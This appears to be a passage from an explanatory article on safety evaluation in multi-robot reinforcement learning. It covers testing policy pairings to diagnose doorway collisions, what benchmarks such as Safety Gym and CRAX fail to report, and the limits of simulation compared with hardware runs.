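When violations return in a team of robots, the operator should change one thing at a time. If robot A starts colliding after B's policy changes, restoring B's old policy shows whether the change caused the collisions. Saving five versions of each robot's policy during training gives 25 pairings to test. Collisions in only a few pairings suggest that the robots learned incompatible behaviours, while collisions in nearly all of them suggest that the doorway itself remains unsafe. After adding a third robot, the operator should repeat the doorway tests, because the earlier ones did not cover three robots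 meeting.

### What common benchmarks leave out

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was designed as a standard way to compare how well algorithms avoid safety violations while they learn. Later benchmarks still rarely report where those violations happen. CRAX breaks down violations during training by task and method, but not by state, so its scores don't show whether agents took small risks everywhere or large ones in a few places. Sometimes the data needed to find out no longer exist. Tetteh and Fleming could not calculate tail costs for some of their training runs because the logs from OmniSafe, a widely used software library, did not contain the cost of each episode.

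Teams get less attention than single agents. CRAX has no multi-agent tests, and only two of the six environments that Kushwaha and colleagues list in their survey support several agents. Some multi-agent tasks also have no doorway or similar narrow passage where agents could meet. In Wang and colleagues' locomotion tests, the "agents" control different joints of one robot, so they can hit a wall but cannot get in each other's way in a passage. Results with a new partner or a larger team would need separate reporting, since an average over familiar teams hides them.

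All six environments in the survey are simulations, and such tests often use more training than is practical on hardware. CRAX's simplest robot makes a decision every 0.008 seconds, so 500 million steps would take 46 days of continuous driving, and ten seeds would take more than a year. A physical run also involves events that simulators do not record. If a supervisor stops a robot just before it hits a shelf, the log shows no collision, although the policy would have caused one. The operator should keep a separate count of these interventions by place, alongside the count of violations.
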